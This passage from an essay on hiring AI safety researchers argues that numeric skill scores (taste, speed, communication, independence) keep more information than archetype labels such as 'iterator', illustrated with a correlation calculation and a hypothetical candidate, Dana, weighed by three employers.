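Psychologists face a similar choice when they describe personality. They can sort people into introverts and extraverts, or give each person a score for extraversion. If most people are near the middle, sorting puts nearly identical people into different groups and puts mild extraverts in the same group as extreme ones.

Replacing a score with a label loses information. Suppose research taste follows a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.5 with later job performance. A taste score then accounts for 25% of the variation in performance (0.5 squared). If we replace the score with a label, "strong" for everyone above average and "weak" for everyone below, the correlation is multiplied by √(2/π), or about 0.80, which is the average distance from the middle of a standard bell curve. It falls to 0.40, so the label accounts for only 16% of the variation.

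A coarse scale can recover much of this. With three equally large groups, "weak", "moderate" and "strong", the correlation is about 0.45 and the grade accounts for 20% of the variance. Rogers-Smith's guide, which grades skills as "strong" or "moderate", already works roughly this way.

The calculation assumes that an employer can measure taste. A mentor's score includes some guesswork, and two mentors may disagree by a full grade, which makes both the score and any label based on the same impression less reliable. MATS's own caveats suggest that researchers don't come in clumps, with many excellent connectors, many excellent iterators and hardly anyone between. If they did, labels would lose little information.

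### One candidate, described twice

Suppose a researcher called Dana applies to three organizations, and a former mentor describes her as an iterator with some of a connector's interest in theory. The employers learn that she would probably be happy working on an existing agenda and wouldn't insist on starting her own, and that she would rather run experiments than manage people. They will also guess that she is fast, because iterators usually are.

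The same mentor then scores her from 1 to 5, where 3 is typical of people who have just finished a research fellowship.

| Quality | Dana | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | 4 | Abandoned two weak projects early, and the third changed what her team measured |
| Speed | 2 | Takes about twice as long as her colleagues to get a first result |
| Communication | 4 | Other teams use her write-ups to repeat her experiments |
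| Independence | 5 | Ran an eight-month project with one check-in a month |
| Seniority | Not scored | Six years in research; has supervised two juniors |

One employer is a lab team with 60 experiments already designed and a senior researcher who has time to help. The scores suggest that the team should look for someone quicker than Dana, since she would spend most of her time on work that doesn't need her judgment. Going by the label, though, the team would want her.

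Another is a nonprofit of eight people whose founder is always traveling. The label is encouraging there too, but the founder can't tell from it whether Dana can work unsupervised. The founder can judge that from her independence score, which probably matters more than the delay in getting her first results.

The remaining employer is a nonprofit of 20 whose senior staff have no time for new recruits. It has advertised for an amplifier, so it might reject Dana on the label alone. But it should at least interview her, because she communicates well and has supervised juniors, so she could take over supervising two people from the founder while continuing her own research.

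The label does include what Dana wants to do, which the scores leave out. Someone with the same scores might be tired of experiments and hope to manage full time, so the nonprofit of 20 would need to ask Dana what she wants before offering her a job that is half supervision. A label is also quicker to assign, since an expert may be able to suggest one after an hour's conversation, while the scores require someone who has watched her work and can compare her with others.

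Employers could also misuse the scores by adding them up. Dana's four scores total 15. A recent graduate with 4 for taste, 5 for speed, 4 for communication and 2 for independence has the same total but would need far more help than Dana. An organization with no spare supervisors should set a minimum for independence before it compares anything else.
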